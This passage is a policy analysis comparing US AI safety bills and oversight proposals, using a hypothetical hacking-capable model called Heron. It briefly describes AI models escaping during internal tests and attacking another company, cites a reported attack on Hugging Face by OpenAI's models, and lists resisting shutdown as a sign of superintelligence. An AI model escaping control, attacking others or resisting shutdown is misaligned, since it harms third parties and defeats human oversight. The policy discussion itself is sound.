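Trahan has since revised the bill. According to her summary of 19 November, the new version would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one, whereas the July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations in several areas. The revision also adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors. A week after the summary, she had not published the revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech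 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Hashim and colleagues think his bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could still help developers, who could presumably challenge a formal refusal in court more easily than a private request from the White House.

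The SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the bill includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Because Maloy is a Republican, this is currently the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties.

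The draft goes beyond testing. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that it could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. (Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal, also called the SAFE AI Act, in which NIST would lead the testing.)

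The table compares these bills with a narrower plan from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tests? | Developers and licensed verifiers, within Commerce rules | Probably verifiers, within Commerce rules | Commerce and its evaluators | Treasury, NSA and CISA, as now |
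| Who runs them? | Licensed verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Agencies, with research centres as outside assessors |
| Who sets the threshold? | No binding federal standard; verifiers judge company frameworks | Commerce regulator | Commerce | Director of the NSA, as now |
| Who may block release? | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency (July version) | Commerce regulator, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary | Nobody gains a new power |
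| What is published? | Reports on each model, with redactions (July version) | Unconfirmed | More than now; details unconfirmed | Criteria for trusted partners |
| When does it take effect? | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Emergency powers almost at once, most measures after 18 months | When agencies adopt it |

Supporters of private verifiers have to explain why Congress shouldn't give the government's testers more money instead. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article defending the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, answers that "the tests don't exist yet". Several competing verifiers might well invent good tests sooner than one agency would, but they would have to compete for the same few specialists.

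The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues the opposite in a review of another framework. It says that with only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry that has to start from nothing. The claim about speed is persuasive only if Congress pays for far more staff than CAISSI has. The claim about independence is less persuasive, because the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would answer to the Commerce Department, where political pressure has already taken away much of CAISSI's freedom to publish. A private verifier could at least reach a conclusion before a cabinet secretary saw it, though under all three bills the government would decide whether to act on it.

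### Separating the standard from the verdict

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary access and classified benchmark, and adding outside checks. Its main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody else with the necessary expertise can catch a mistake.

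Suppose the NSA's staff assume that a model is dangerous only if it can attack a network for a week without help, and they judge every model by that threshold. If criminals can do serious damage with a model that works for only an hour at a time, the NSA will miss the danger each time, however carefully it runs the test. An outside assessor might question the assumption, but an official who had set the threshold would have a reason to defend it.

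Under the plan, the Defense Department would choose assessors from its federally funded research and development centres, which are run by universities or non-profits and work mainly for the government. The candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The federal government approves cloud computing services in a similar way.

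These centres depend on the government for money rather than on AI developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. The Defense Department would choose who checks the NSA, which is one of its own agencies and sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on the list. The department could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing a centre that gets little or no money from the NSA and letting it report disagreements to Congress.

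Under the other half of the plan, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get a model early. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. A water company, for example, could then see whether it qualified and complain if officials passed it over. At present officials clear partners without public criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether they choose the organisations most in need of protection or those with the best connections.

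The Federation of American Scientists admits that outside assessment would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The centres could examine the benchmark before any model arrived, which would not delay developers. If they also rechecked each result and this took ten days, either the NSA would have only 20 of its 30 days left for its own tests or the developer would have to wait longer. Rechecking only models close to the threshold would avoid most of this delay.

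The federation's objection to combined roles also applies to the SAFE AI Act, under which the Commerce Department would set the standards, employ the evaluators and decide whether to block a model. The bill's sponsors could adopt the federation's remedy and have an outside body check the standards. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts already divide the work between officials and private verifiers.

### An imagined model

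Imagine that one of the five largest American developers has trained a model called Heron, which can take over a well-defended company network in four of ten attempts. The developer wants to sell Heron to everyone but limit its strongest hacking features to vetted customers. Heron exceeds the NSA's secret threshold. An independent verifier agrees that Heron is dangerous but thinks the restrictions will probably work.

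On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the NSA's role compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models for 30 days before release, and the agency could take another 30 days. The review would include chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

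| Arrangement | Who outside the company tests Heron? | Likely result | If the developer refuses to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA, if the developer volunteers | Trusted partners get Heron after up to 30 days; the developer decides on wider release | No penalty under the order, though officials have other powers |
| Federation of American Scientists | NSA, with a research centre as a check | The same, unless the centre finds a mistake | The same |
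| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier | Release with restrictions, unless the Commerce Secretary finds an emergency | Fines |
| MONITOR Act | An independent verifier | Release waits for the regulator's approval | No lawful release |
| SAFE AI Act, after 18 months | Government evaluators | Release only if Heron meets federal standards | Penalties, and perhaps a ban on release |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Release within about 60 days, usually after the developer makes the changes the NSA recommends | No lawful release |

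The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts could lead to different outcomes even if the same verifier wrote the same report. The FRONTIER Act allows Heron to go on sale unless an official intervenes, while the MONITOR Act keeps it off the market until an official approves it. An understaffed regulator would therefore let too much through under the FRONTIER Act and hold too much back under the MONITOR Act.

Fines might not deter a very large company. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set them at up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A developer that left one violation uncorrected for a year would owe at most $365 million, and it might be willing to pay that to release a successful model on time.

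Suppose that Heron escapes during one of the developer's own tests and attacks another company, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A licence to release Heron would come too late to prevent this. The SAFE AI Act would do more, because government evaluators would test Heron before the company used it internally and might find the problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend development or internal use, but only if either presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains.

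Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after certain incidents, but it might not apply to the Hugging Face attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

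If the developer finished Heron six months after the SAFE AI Act passed, most of the Act would not yet apply. Officials could use the emergency power to stop an immediate danger, but Heron might be too risky to sell widely without posing one.

Anthropic's draft bill sets the highest threshold for stopping a model. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If experts expected criminals to use Heron to cause $300 million in damage without killing or seriously injuring anyone, the department could not ask a court to block it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could suspend the model. At present the government might use an export control order, as it did against Anthropic in June. Hashim (2026),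 in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could therefore make it harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

### Objections to binding tests

A compulsory review could delay useful models. Under the American AI Security Act, a bank that wanted Heron to find flaws in its own software might have to wait two months, while criminals used whatever models they already had. The bill limits the delay by letting a developer release a model if the government misses its deadline. However, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a rule is only effective if the evaluator has enough capacity, since a developer can wait for an overworked agency to run out of time. Congress would have to decide whether an unfinished test counts as a pass or a failure, and both options are problematic if there are too few testers.

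Supporters of binding rules can reply that the voluntary system already causes delays, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June. A law would at least tell companies in advance how long they might wait. Giving trusted defenders early access, as the current order does, would also help the bank.

President Trump worries about competition with China and opposes most measures that could slow the industry. CAISI judged in July that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the leading American models. A two-month review could reduce that lead by a third, but the delay need not grow with every release. If a company keeps working on its next model during the review, every model, including the tenth, reaches customers two months late.

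The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could slow the research itself. If American companies improved their models more slowly than Chinese companies did, their lead would shrink every month. This objection is much stronger against those limits than against a short test before release. Supporters could answer that a lead is worth little if China can steal the models. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the world's most pressing problems, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing them, and suggests that Congress could require companies to improve their security before training more powerful models.

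Some developers also seem willing to accept a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. But he has delayed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he also suggests that legislators consider a 60- to 90-day wait before companies use powerful new models to develop their successors.

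The tests may be the weakest part of any binding scheme. A company that lost months of sales because of a test as faulty as SWE-bench Pro, or a result as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, would have good reason to sue. If Congress named particular tests in a law, replacing the bad ones might take years.

None of the three bills has to work that way. King likes the FRONTIER Act because it leaves technical details to the verifiers, who can change their methods without waiting for Congress. A regulator under the other bills could also revise its tests. The drawback is that who chooses the tests matters more when Congress writes less into the law.

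Legislators could also treat good and bad results differently, since a model that fails to carry out an attack in a test may still be able to do so. A law could let officials restrict a model after a demonstrated attack, but not accept a pass as proof of safety or as protection from lawsuits. Immature tests would remain in government even if legislators refused to use them, because the NSA already uses a benchmark that no outsider can check.

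A few legislators think requiring companies to test their models is not enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, usually defined as AI that greatly exceeds human ability. They reasonably argue that no existing test could show such a system to be safe. But their ban would also need tests, so that officials could determine whether a model had become superintelligent. The bill's signs of superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down, both of which are hard to measure.

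### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, they will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

A simple majority is enough in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto whatever passes. Wiblin considers 60 votes probably achievable for an AI bill. Overriding a veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber, would be much harder:

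| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |

Those Republican votes are conceivable. Senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have supported action on AI, and 64% of Americans said in a September AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, a group that wants compulsory audits of leading developers, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. But a legislator who supports compulsory incident reports may still oppose a licence, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

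State laws are another obstacle. The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, but Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override those laws while letting the government block unsafe models. Companies have more reason to accept federal tests if they no longer have to satisfy several states too. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that prevents states from going further, and is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

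Any law might also take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would take effect about 18 months after the president signed it. Developers could release several generations of models before then. The sponsors could shorten the wait for the parts that need little preparation, such as incident reports, and give the government longer to hire and train evaluators.

Congress could fund CAISSI and question company employees sooner. Wiblin suggests putting the money into a bill that the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. The centre would need more staff under the SAFE AI Act, and probably under the other two bills, so the money would be useful whichever one passed. Committees can question employees under oath, and Wiblin would have them ask whether any company has withheld safety test results because they were embarrassing.
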